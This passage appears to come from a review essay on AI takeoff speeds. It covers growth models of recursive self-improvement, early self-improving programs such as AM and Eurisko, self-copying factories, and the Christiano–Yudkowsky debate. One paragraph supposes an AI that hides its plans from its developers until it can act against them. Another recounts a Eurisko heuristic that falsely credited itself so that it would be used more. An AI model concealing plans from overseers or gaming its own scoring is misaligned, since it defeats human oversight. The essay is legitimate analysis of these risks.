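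Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different model. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, that compares how strongly a gain in AI boosts later research with how much harder the next gain has become. In Jones's equation, this number is r. When the number is above 1, a small extra gain grows with each development cycle, but at most by a factor equal to the number. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain grows by a factor of at most 2.25 in a year, and the company can exceed that only by shortening the cycle, however much money and compute it adds.

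Burtsev's model also distinguishes the speed of progress from its acceleration. A company with a huge research budget can make rapid progress with a reproduction number below 1. Another company's number can rise above 1 while its progress still looks ordinary, because the extra growth starts near zero. The steepness of a benchmark curve is therefore poor evidence of whether a loop has started to feed itself.

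### The scale changes the curve

All of these results depend on what A measures. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord notes that neither description is obviously the right one.

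The exponent p also depends on the scale. If p is 1.5 for some measure of AI, it is 2 for the square root of that measure and 1.25 for its square. These changes keep p on the same side of 1, but taking the logarithm doesn't, since it turns exponential growth into a straight line and can turn accelerating growth into a plain exponential. A true singularity remains after all of these changes, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. It can disappear on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a system answers correctly.

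Modellers often avoid this problem by letting A stand for efficiency, as in L = CA. Efficiency has a natural unit, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI workers on the same chips. Tadepalli makes the general point that the level of technology has no natural units, so researchers can estimate a ratio like r from data but not β separately. But when A stands for efficiency, the model no longer describes intelligence. Ord calls its runaway case a labour explosion, meaning an enormous number of workers who may be no cleverer than before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that efficiency could accelerate while capabilities did not, for example if there were a hard ceiling on what the models could learn to do.

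### Whether returns hold up

A constant p also assumes that returns stay the same as improvements accumulate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) says he thinks this is very unlikely. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which requires rapid growth to continue through many rounds of improvement. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI doesn't help, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

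Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but Jones's equation already accounts for this with the exponent β. Harder ideas make the loop fade only if β is greater than λ. In the example with β at 0.5, every doubling needed 41 per cent more research than the last and still arrived sooner. An objection based on diminishing returns therefore has to show that research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows. Thorstad accepts that some defenders of the hypothesis include diminishing returns in their models, but argues that they still need to provide strong evidence for the growth they predict.

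His own main example from computing favours them. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept this going from 1971 to 2014 even though each unit of research effort became 18 times less productive, so they must have raised their effort about 18-fold. A little over four doublings of effort therefore produced about 21 doublings of transistors, which makes r about 5 in Jones's equation. If the chip designers had been programs running on their own chips, in numbers proportional to the transistors, returns like these would have made progress accelerate strongly, at least until the time needed to build factories limited it.

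The same calculation weakens part of Thorstad's case against Bostrom, who modelled the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises in step with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, p is 1. Bostrom got p = 2 by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supported this with Moore's law, treating the effort behind it as roughly constant. Thorstad is right that the effort was not constant, but putting the 18-fold increase into Jones's equation, with λ at 1, only lowers p from 2 to about 1.8. Although the effort per *doubling* rose 18-fold, the effort per additional transistor on a chip, the kind of quantity in Bostrom's formula, fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

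A better objection, from Thorstad, is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The logarithmic Elo scale explains some of this pattern in chess and Go, but it's not obvious that a similar explanation applies to weather prediction.

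Defenders of the software loop have a strongest reply to Thorstad, which is that the loop needs only a growing supply of AI labour, not a proportional rise in intelligence. Greater efficiency increases that supply by definition. This reply assumes that more workers can substitute for better ones, which Tadepalli finds implausible for research as a whole. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and also learn to do more of the remaining ones. Both have to improve fast enough, and extra progress on one can't make up for too little on the other.

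Thorstad also objects to arguing from a single moment. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent machines. His example was Alan Turing, who was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that the pattern lasts. The objection is sound against Chalmers but weaker against the record of Moore's law, which covers four decades, although Thorstad can fairly add that many experts expected that trend to end in the 2020s or thought it had already ended.

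A feedback loop can produce large gains even if it eventually fades. If a line of research has a limit, Burtsev's reproduction number falls towards zero as AI approaches it, so each burst of self-amplification ends unless a breakthrough moves the limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do, and suggests that the best possible software would far outperform the brain. A 100,000-fold gain is about 17 doublings, and a takeoff driven by software needs good returns over roughly that range. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote in reply to recent sceptics, uses evidence on machine-learning progress and a new growth model, and concludes only that the singularity hypothesis still demands serious attention.

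### How much depends on passing 1

Over a finite range, the threshold at p = 1 matters less than its prominence in the theory suggests. If AI research is fully automated, efficiency can rise 100,000-fold before reaching its limit, and p stays constant throughout, the equation gives these times for the full increase.

| p | If the first doubling takes six months | If the first doubling takes one month |
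|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 380 years | 63 years |
| 0.95 | 11 years | 22 months |
| 1 | 8.3 years | 17 months |
| 1.05 | 6.4 years | 13 months |
| 1.5 | 20 months | 3.4 months |

A loop with r = 0.95, which slowly fades, and one with r = 1.05, which slowly accelerates, differ in duration by less than a factor of two. The length of the first doubling makes a sixfold difference in every row of the table. A fading loop that starts fast enough can therefore finish in less than two years, while an accelerating one that starts slowly can take more than six. Showing that r is slightly below or above 1 doesn't settle whether the takeoff will be slow or fast. Gradualists and their critics would also have to agree on how quickly AI was improving when automation became complete.

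The equation doesn't determine any of these numbers, and measuring r more precisely would be of limited help. Whether a singularity occurs depends on returns at every level of A up to infinity, and Ord points out that better returns in one range can make up for poor returns in another. So measurements from the past few years can't confirm or rule out an explosion without an assumption about returns at other levels of A. Near the threshold, ordinary measurement error is also enough to make it unclear which side AI research is on.

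*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises the more practical concern that the Jones model may mislead when applied far outside the conditions observed so far. Human research teams have never grown a thousandfold while their computers stayed the same, and beyond some point the extra researchers may have little left to do in parallel. The post proposes experiments such as giving researchers randomly assigned amounts of compute. This would measure how much progress depends on hardware when talent is plentiful, which past growth rates don't show because companies expanded their staff and computers together.

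## Tools that improve tools: earlier attempts at bootstrapping

Long before AI could write software, engineers built tools to help them improve their tools, and some of them hoped the gains would compound. Their results can't be used to estimate r, but they show where such loops tend to stall. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the case of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools, and he then led a skilled team that pursued it for years. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, who saw a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, most of them for the first time. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

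*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the implications of tools that improve tools. Hanson begins with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist for money because it has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use them to make its tool developers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson accepts that tools improve one another in cycles, and that progress is especially quick when the cycles are short and the tools help one another a lot. But he argues that these bursts of progress usually run out, and he counts only three in history that changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asks what evidence would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a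 tiny chance of success.

Engelbart came closer to running UberTool than anyone else Hanson knew of. He understood early that computers were unusually good at helping to improve computers, and he knew in some detail what the tools would look like. Yet his team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson argues that this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools. He doubts that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He also questions why a small team of AIs would pull ahead of the rest of the world when a small human team with the right vision could not.

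### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but for a different reason. He argues that most of the work of thinking happens in mental processes that people can't observe in themselves, and that Engelbart's tools helped only with the visible part. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 per cent, because the software can't help with finding good arguments. The same applies to inventing the next computer tool.

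A small team also takes most of the advances it uses from outside. If it creates only 1 per cent of them itself, a 50 per cent improvement in its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks a gain that small would go unnoticed, since companies and universities routinely hinder their scientists by far more.

He measures the strength of such a loop by k, a number borrowed from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. In a loop of improving tools, k is the size of each new gain as a fraction of the gain that made it possible. If k stays below 1, the gains shrink each round and add up to a limited total. In one of his examples, a 50 per cent boost to a team's productivity leads to another of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent. The team ends up about 67 per cent more productive, which is not enough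 to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains.

Yudkowsky's figures are illustrations, and Hanson challenged them. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive than the tools of the 1950s did, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only gains that help to produce further gains count. That distinction is fair, but computing has had plenty of such gains. Nobody could lay out a modern processor with billions of transistors without using earlier processors. The loop in chip design was therefore much stronger than the loop through the mouse, yet it produced steady exponential growth, not an explosion, and chipmakers had to keep adding researchers.

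In one sense Engelbart succeeded. As Yudkowsky says, computer mice did take over the world, but they spread slowly and broadly and became part of ordinary economic growth. This is the gradualist picture, in which thousands of firms improve one another's tools and none absorbs the rest. Yudkowsky thinks AI breaks the pattern because it can do the hidden thinking itself, and could in time replace the outside engineers as well. Engelbart's failure is much weaker evidence about tools that replace people than about tools that help them.

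This reply only partly answers Hanson's point about small insights. A language model trained on a large share of what programmers have published starts with many of the insights that Engelbart's team lacked, but not with those that people will have only after using the next tool. A company can get further ahead if its own AI workers can supply those insights than if it has to wait for customers to find the tool's faults.

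Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the framework. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products keep competitors closer together. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He focused mostly on this and on how past wins help a competitor win again. Hanson didn't see that past wins helped AIs more than they helped human teams with tools.

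### Programs that improved themselves and stopped

Software offers a cleaner test than Engelbart's team, because a program can work on itself without people in between. An optimising compiler translates programmers' code into processor instructions and rearranges them to run faster. A compiler is also a program, so programmers can run it on its own code to get a faster compiler. If they run this faster compiler on the same code, they get an identical copy, because the first round changed only the compiler's speed, not its output.

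A compiler that stops searching for improvements when its time runs out can make slight further gains by recompiling itself, since a faster version gets through more of the search. Yudkowsky supposes that the first round makes the compiler 20 per cent faster and that each further gain is a fifth the size of the one before (k = 0.2). The total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and never passes 25. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a similar illustration, with a gain of perhaps 20 per cent, then 3, and after a few more rounds nothing. He reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for software that also gets better at improving itself, and knew of no working example at the time.

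The most ambitious early attempts were two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM, which appeared in 1976, explored mathematics. It stored each concept as a short piece of code that tested whether something was an example of it. AM changed or combined these pieces of code, then looked for examples of the new concept and for patterns among them. For example, it could take the test for a set whose members are all sets, replace "set" with "list", and get a test for a list whose members are all lists. Lenat supplied rules of thumb, called heuristics, that steered the program towards promising changes. In this way AM arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

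AM's discoveries then tapered off. In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributes much of its early success to Lisp, the programming language he used, which is closely related to mathematics. Many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one often produced another. As AM built new concepts from earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and fewer of the changes produced useful ideas. AM also kept using the same methods as its subject matter changed. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown conclude that AM was ultimately limited by its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

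Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as a subject to explore, so that it could improve its own methods of discovery. For a long time, this went badly. Many heuristics contained more than a page of code, and changing them almost always made them useless or worse. Over six years, Lenat broke them into many small, labelled parts, shrinking the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the changes began to work again. Eurisko designed fleets that beat every human entrant in a tournament of the war game Traveller, and it won again the next year under changed rules. It also found new designs for three-dimensional computer chips.

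Even so, Eurisko's improvements did not lead to enough further improvements to keep it going. As it ran out of things to try in Traveller, its list of tasks for the game shrank over several days until the program merged it back into a general list for games. Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would rewrite the code that controlled it, but every such change caused bugs. He also did some of the work himself, removing errors and unpromising heuristics from the overnight runs. One heuristic had inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which made the program use it more often. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the long-missing files in a public archive in 2023. Eurisko can run again, and outsiders can now examine how much both programs did without Lenat.

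Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a loop also breaks when a program can't use its new concepts as raw material for the next round. AM found prime numbers with a rule that created a new concept whenever some, but not all, examples of one concept were also examples of another, and it could apply the same rule to the result. AM's greatest leap, from collections of objects to numbers, used a different rule. This rule replaced every object in a collection with the same symbol, so that five apples and five chairs both became five identical marks. AM could use it only once, because the marks had no internal structure for the rule to work on.

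In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) broadened his diagnosis, arguing that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows very little learns slowly. Even Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. His remedy was Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that his staff entered by hand. It had about half a million entries, and he expected it to grow about a hundredfold by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he thought, letting Cyc learn from online texts would become more efficient than entering knowledge by hand. He gave 1 September 1994 as a tongue-in-cheek date for this crossover, but the crossover did not come. Language models eventually learned from online text on a huge scale, but without a hand-built base like Cyc. Lenat was right that a learner needs broad knowledge, though not about how to supply it, so the failure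 of his programs is weak evidence about systems that start with that knowledge.

### The condition for keeping going

The comparison between λ and β in Jones's equation also applies to each round of these older loops. If a round makes toolmakers s times as productive *at making the next tool*, and the next equally large improvement takes d times as much work, the next round takes d/s times as long as this one. The loop therefore keeps its pace only if s is at least as large as d.

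AM's d kept rising as its definitions grew longer, while its s stayed near 1 because its heuristics never improved. The self-compiled compiler had an s of exactly 1 after the first round. In Yudkowsky's version of Engelbart's case, s was 1.02, so the loop would have slowed if each new tool had been even 3 per cent harder to invent than the last.

None of these cases had a large s, but that doesn't show a large s is impossible. They are a reason to distrust productivity measures that don't capture the effect on the next round of improvement. When an AI company's programmers write twice as much code, s doubles only if a lack of code was holding back the next model.

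### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

By the 2000s, many AI researchers had concluded from this history that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall examines whether they were right to extend the failure of particular programs to all possible ones. He uses "universality" for a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. This is a different threshold from human-level AI, because people might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another like itself, without either the people or the machine being able to build anything more intelligent.

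Hall sets out three arguments that no such level exists:

- Every animal that learns has a clear ceiling. People also mature into a fairly fixed understanding of the world and don't experience runaway self-improvement.
- Half a century of attempts had failed. The programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a narrow area, and the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them.
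- A learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow for problems of any size.

On the other side, he cites Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of prediction, which describes an ideal learner that finds any regularity in any data. No computer can run it, but Hall sees no barrier to ever closer approximations. He also points to evolution, which builds new structures out of old ones much as AM did. It should have stalled at single-celled life but didn't, so he infers that some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows. He adds that people often feel that only time and memory limit what they can learn, and that human technology has carried our species far beyond the range of its closest relatives.

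Hall concludes that universality is possible and finds the scientific community the most compelling example of it. An individual scientist forgets, ages, dies and gets stuck in old ideas, but science as a whole has no obvious upper limit. Hall also uses this example to answer the argument about bias, since a community contains people with many different biases, some of which will suit the problem. Hall adds that if engineers can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them.

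His argument better supports the claim that there is no ceiling than the claim that growth will be rapid. He says that science and technology have improved themselves along an exponential trend, but Jones attributes much of that trend to a growing number of researchers. A community of fixed size could keep learning forever and still progress more slowly each decade. Most of the evidence against universality has a similar weakness, since it comes from brains and programs that may have been below the threshold.

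Hall concludes from this that takeoff would be slower. Self-improvement can't feed on itself without limit until there is a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He adds several practical delays. In 2007 he estimated that only the world's ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and those were already being used for other work. People take years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field, and even a complete theory of the mind would take years to turn into working software.

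He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He was wrong about programmers. OpenAI has published an account of how its research staff use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes 2026 as the year this way of working took off at OpenAI, as it did almost everywhere. People disagree about whether these systems count as human-level AI, but AI became useful for programming well before it matched people in all areas.

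Hall had extrapolated from automatic programming, which was then one of the least developed parts of AI. A colleague had told him that this was because a machine may need any amount of knowledge about the world to understand a short description of what a program should do. Language models learned much of that knowledge from text. Lenat's conditions for automated discovery, which required a program to be able to carry out or simulate experiments, would have been a better guide. A computer can run code and check the result within seconds, while a truck driver's mistake can kill someone.

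The failed forecast removes one of Hall's delays, because AI can now help to write its successors before it equals a research scientist, but his requirement for a community remains. A company that has trained one model can easily create a large community by running thousands of copies at once. But the copies share the same training and therefore much the same biases, so they may all get stuck in the same place, which is the problem Hall's community was supposed to solve. A company might need several differently trained models, or human colleagues, to get the variety he had in mind.

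Hall's own arithmetic also implies that "slower" progress could still be fast. He calculates that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware progress alone would let the same software run 1,000 times as fast for the same money. It could take a university course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. This assumes that computing power doubles every year. If it doubled every two years, as transistor counts usually have, the speed-up would be 32-fold and the lifetime's work would take more than a year.

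### Factories that copy themselves

Machines that build other machines can also create a feedback loop. John von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that can become explosive. Self-copying is physically possible, since living cells do it, but Hall noted in 2007 that no engineered manufacturing system could.

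The proposal that featured most in the takeoff debate was molecular manufacturing, which the American engineer Eric Drexler developed in the 1980s. Tiny machines would build products by putting atoms or molecules in chosen places. A machine that could make almost anything could make a better version of itself. Chris Phoenix, who researched designs for molecular factories, argued that a crude general-purpose fabricator would quickly lead to much better ones. Fabricators could also double their number repeatedly by building copies, so a laboratory could soon have a factory. Yudkowsky cites a calculation that some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days. At that speed, any group with a week's lead would seem to have an unbeatable advantage.

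Yudkowsky raises several objections to that inference in his essay *Total Nano Domination*. A group with a billion fabricators still has to design something useful for them to build. Self-copying also comes in degrees. A machine might make 25, 50 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside, so many countries could approach full self-copying at about the same time. The slowest step may be finding and fixing design faults, since software takes enormous work even though programmers have complete control over every bit. For these reasons he was willing to believe that molecular manufacturing would arrive gradually, with no state or company gaining a sudden advantage.

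Yudkowsky worried about the period after that. If a factory makes all its own parts and the research happens inside the same system, an improvement can feed straight into the next one. Today, a laboratory that makes a battery 50 per cent better may never get it to market. In his scenario, rival states run emulations, detailed computer simulations of human brains, at 10,000 times human speed. One state finds a way to make its emulations 50 per cent faster, fifty minutes before anyone else. In those fifty minutes, its rivals get about a year of thinking time and its own researchers get about a year and a half, and they might use the difference to find the next improvement. To illustrate the importance of supply chains, Yudkowsky imagines sending a modern computer back to 1950. He guesses that it would not let its owner take over the world, because the owner couldn't make more of them, but that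 a molecular factory with a library of designs might.

### Hanson's objection to self-sufficiency

Hanson answered with his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky means economic self-sufficiency). He argues that people who think about the future picture small, independent groups like our ancestors' tribes, and underestimate how much everyone now depends on others. Writers imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, though hardly anyone wants to build one in Antarctica, which would be easier. Besides controlling atoms, Drexler's factory would have to handle its own quality control, waste and breakdowns without human help, which Hanson thought would take far better AI than existed at the time. Better technology makes small isolated groups more capable, but it also helps groups that trade, which stay well ahead.

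He sees the same assumption in the idea of a small AI project overtaking the world. For that to happen, progress in the project's field would have to depend only on advances within that field, the project would have to be able to keep making those advances by itself, and the field would have to be powerful enough to dominate everything else. This argument counts against a *local* takeoff but leaves open a fast one shared across the economy.

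In the comments they reprint, Hanson and Yudkowsky distinguished automation from local production. Yudkowsky pointed out that automating one step of a process helps little while people still do the others, in line with Amdahl's law. He expected automation to spread gradually, with operators looking after larger and larger systems and eventually disappearing in some cases. Hanson agreed, but said that fully automated factories might still specialise and send parts to one another.

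Yudkowsky offered computers as evidence to the contrary. A typical computer did its hard calculations on its own general-purpose chips instead of sending them to distant specialised machines, even though sending data was very cheap. That was a reasonable observation in 2008, but people who use a leading AI model today usually send their requests to a distant data centre full of specialised chips. Computing, too, turned to specialised machines when a calculation became demanding enough.

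### A factory that must buy a tenth of its parts

An example shows how much the last few parts matter. Suppose a factory can build a copy of itself in a month, and every copy does the same. If each factory makes all its own parts, the number of factories doubles every month.

Now suppose that each copy needs a tenth of its parts from outside suppliers. At first the suppliers can deliver enough for 1,000 new factories a month, and their output grows by 20 per cent a year. For eleven months this doesn't limit growth. Then there are 2,048 factories, ready to build another 2,048, but the suppliers can deliver parts for only about 1,180.

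In a third case, the owner refuses to buy anything and makes the missing tenth of the parts in-house, at a tenth of the speed. The other nine-tenths still take 0.9 months, but the last tenth takes a month, so each doubling takes 1.9 months.

| Factories after | Makes every part at full speed | Buys a tenth of its parts | Makes that tenth itself, ten times as slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4,096 | 3,230 | 64 |
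| 24 months | 16.8 million | 18,900 | 4,096 |
| 36 months | 69 billion | 37,700 | 262,144 |

After two years, the factories that buy parts take about a year to double, and that time keeps rising towards the suppliers' 3.8 years. Buying fewer parts doesn't help for long. If each copy needed only 1 per cent of its parts from outside, the same suppliers could equip ten times as many factories, but this would delay the shortage by only a little over three months. A factory that makes 99 per cent of its own parts therefore grows much more like one that makes 90 per cent than like one that makes them all.

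In the last column, both men are right at different times. The isolated factories are far behind for the first two years, as Hanson would expect, and they overtake the buyers during the third. Whether they overtake depends on how slow they are at making the parts they used to buy. If they are ten times as slow, they overtake the buyers easily. If they were more than about 450 times as slow, each doubling would take longer than 3.8 years and they would never catch up.

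The example understates how fast the buyers could grow, because real suppliers expand when demand surges, and the new factories could build equipment for them. The suppliers would then be part of the feedback loop, and growth could speed up again without any factory becoming self-sufficient. But the boom would also show up in the orders of many other companies, so outsiders could see it coming.

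## The argument that weaker versions come first

Factories that buy parts from outside would give the world warning through their suppliers' order books. Christiano expects warning for a more general reason, which is that people can usually build a poor version of something before they can build a good one. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), the essay that introduced his economic test, he made this his main argument for a slow takeoff:

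1. Whatever the most powerful AI can do, a slightly worse version is easier to build.
2. Many capable, well-funded people will be trying to build useful AI, so somebody will build the worse version as soon as it is possible.
3. The worse version is already very valuable. It would speed up growth and strengthen armies almost as much as the better one.
4. People will therefore use it, and the world will already be changing fast when the better version arrives.

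On this view, annual growth rises from 3 per cent to 30 per cent before it reaches 3,000 per cent. Christiano thinks the history of technology supports the argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also argues from competition. If one company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that would transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in those six months.

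### How much earlier the weaker version comes

Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker version nearly always exists first, but he thinks it may come only an hour earlier. His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in 1942. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out of the pile in six-inch steps. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After a further twelve-inch pull, it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The pile's k, a measure Yudkowsky also uses for loops of improving tools, had reached 1.0006.

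In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold, since a loop with k at 0.999 behaves very differently from one at 1.001. The two do diverge, but only after many rounds. At the pile's k of 1.0006, the gain per round takes about 1,150 rounds to double. The pile completed that many in two minutes, but an AI company that needed six months for each round would take more than 570 years. Over twenty rounds, the gains add up to 19.8 times the first one if k is 0.999, and to 20.2 times if it is 1.001.

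The threshold is therefore abrupt only if generations are very short or k rises well above 1. Yudkowsky's scenario has both, because his AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals extra computers instead of waiting for a new chip factory. The Chicago pile was slow only because 0.6 per cent of its neutrons came out late. If it had reached 1.0006 without counting those neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether the weaker AI comes years or hours earlier depends heavily on the generation time, so Ord's reasons for doubting that generations can become very short also count against this objection.

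Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile's reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands AI that well, so developers could be close to a threshold without knowing it.

### Neglected approaches

Christiano's second premise could fail if hardly anyone is pursuing the approach that leads to powerful AI. Yudkowsky argues that Christiano assumes there are no "secrets" about AI, using the investor Peter Thiel's word for things that people could find out but few have. If investors had put a trillion dollars into slightly the wrong kind of AI, a small group could then spend a billion dollars on the right kind before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Similarly, the world was spending far more on other ways of travelling when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane.

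Christiano replies that big jumps are common in fields that few people work in and rare in crowded ones. He thinks AlphaGo improved so much on earlier Go programs because a large laboratory took on a problem that mostly individual programmers had worked on. New approaches also usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In an important field, people usually notice a new approach and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, as he thinks they did with solar power, digital computers and deep learning.

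A critic objected that this depends on how one defines a field. In 1903, flight was a fairly crowded field if it included balloons and airships, but powered aeroplanes alone were not. After any surprise, one can say that the successful approach was its own uncrowded field. Christiano answered that such surprises should then also be common in energy, rockets and semiconductors, where he thinks they account for only a small share of progress. This is a fair test, but it shows only that such surprises are rare in general. A single one in AI could be enough to cause a fast takeoff, and Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, though unlikely within five.

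### Thresholds of usefulness

Yudkowsky objects most strongly to the claim that a slightly worse AI is almost as valuable. He argues that a system can have 95 per cent of the technology and none of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not powered aeroplanes at all, not even ones that flew 80 per cent slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The underlying growth is equally smooth each year, but going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes all of society.

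Some thresholds depend on what other people would do. An AI that wants to act against its developers has reason to wait while it can hide only 95 per cent of its plans, and reason to act once it can hide them all. A slight improvement in its abilities could therefore change its behaviour completely.

Christiano replies that developers will choose designs that are useful early. If a general ability to learn is extremely valuable, they will accept a slow or expensive system that has it, so the ability will first appear in a weak form. He also argues that if AI can go from having almost no effect to ending the world, some AI products should go from earning nothing to earning $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky does not expect such products, because he thinks regulators would hold them back. His explanation is consistent, but it removes one of the few ways to test his view in advance.

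### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's best example of a threshold is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. If AI improves in the same way, a developer could enlarge its models several times with modest results, then enlarge them once more and get something that can outcompete everyone.

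Christiano calls this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but thinks the analogy is weak. Evolution favoured whatever helped chimpanzees survive and reproduce, not the ability to do science or invent tools, so simple changes could have made them far better at technology without being much use to them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to hire a sales department, and whose sales leap when it finally does. A company that cared about profit would have hired one years earlier, and AI developers care a great deal about whether their products are useful. Christiano therefore expects the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought it would almost certainly be powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage over the world of 2018.

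He adds that the leap from apes to humans is strong evidence for jumps in intelligence only if smooth improvement was unlikely to produce it. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent belief that intelligence improves in jumps, and thinks that this would have guaranteed the leap. If smooth improvement had a 50 per cent chance of producing the same leap, because evolution was selecting for other things, the evidence raises the belief in jumps only to 33 per cent. If that chance was 10 per cent, the belief rises to 71 per cent. Yudkowsky replies that explanations made to excuse an awkward fact often have a low probability to begin with, which amounts to choosing the 10 per cent figure, though neither man has a way to measure the chance.

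Yudkowsky's main reply is that chimpanzees are of little use because they lack general intelligence. Building a nuclear plant takes skills in physics, chemistry and metallurgy that none of our ancestors needed. Evolution selected human brains for chipping stone axes, carrying water and outwitting other people, and those same brains turned out to be able to do the rest. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so there must be a fairly small change to an ape's brain that gives it a huge range of abilities. He grants that AI may develop somewhat differently because developers aim for generality. But a developer could still find a similarly small change, and Christiano's argument requires that no one find it until less general AI has spent years transforming the economy.

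This shows that such a change is possible, but not that it will happen suddenly in AI. About seven million years of intermediate steps separate the common ancestor from modern humans. *Homo erectus* spread over most of the Old World and probably had some language. People with essentially modern brains spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers, and they needed writing, science and accumulated knowledge before they could build a reactor. This supports Christiano's claim that weaker versions exist, but AI can learn much of that knowledge from text instead of rediscovering it, so it could pass through the later stages far more quickly.

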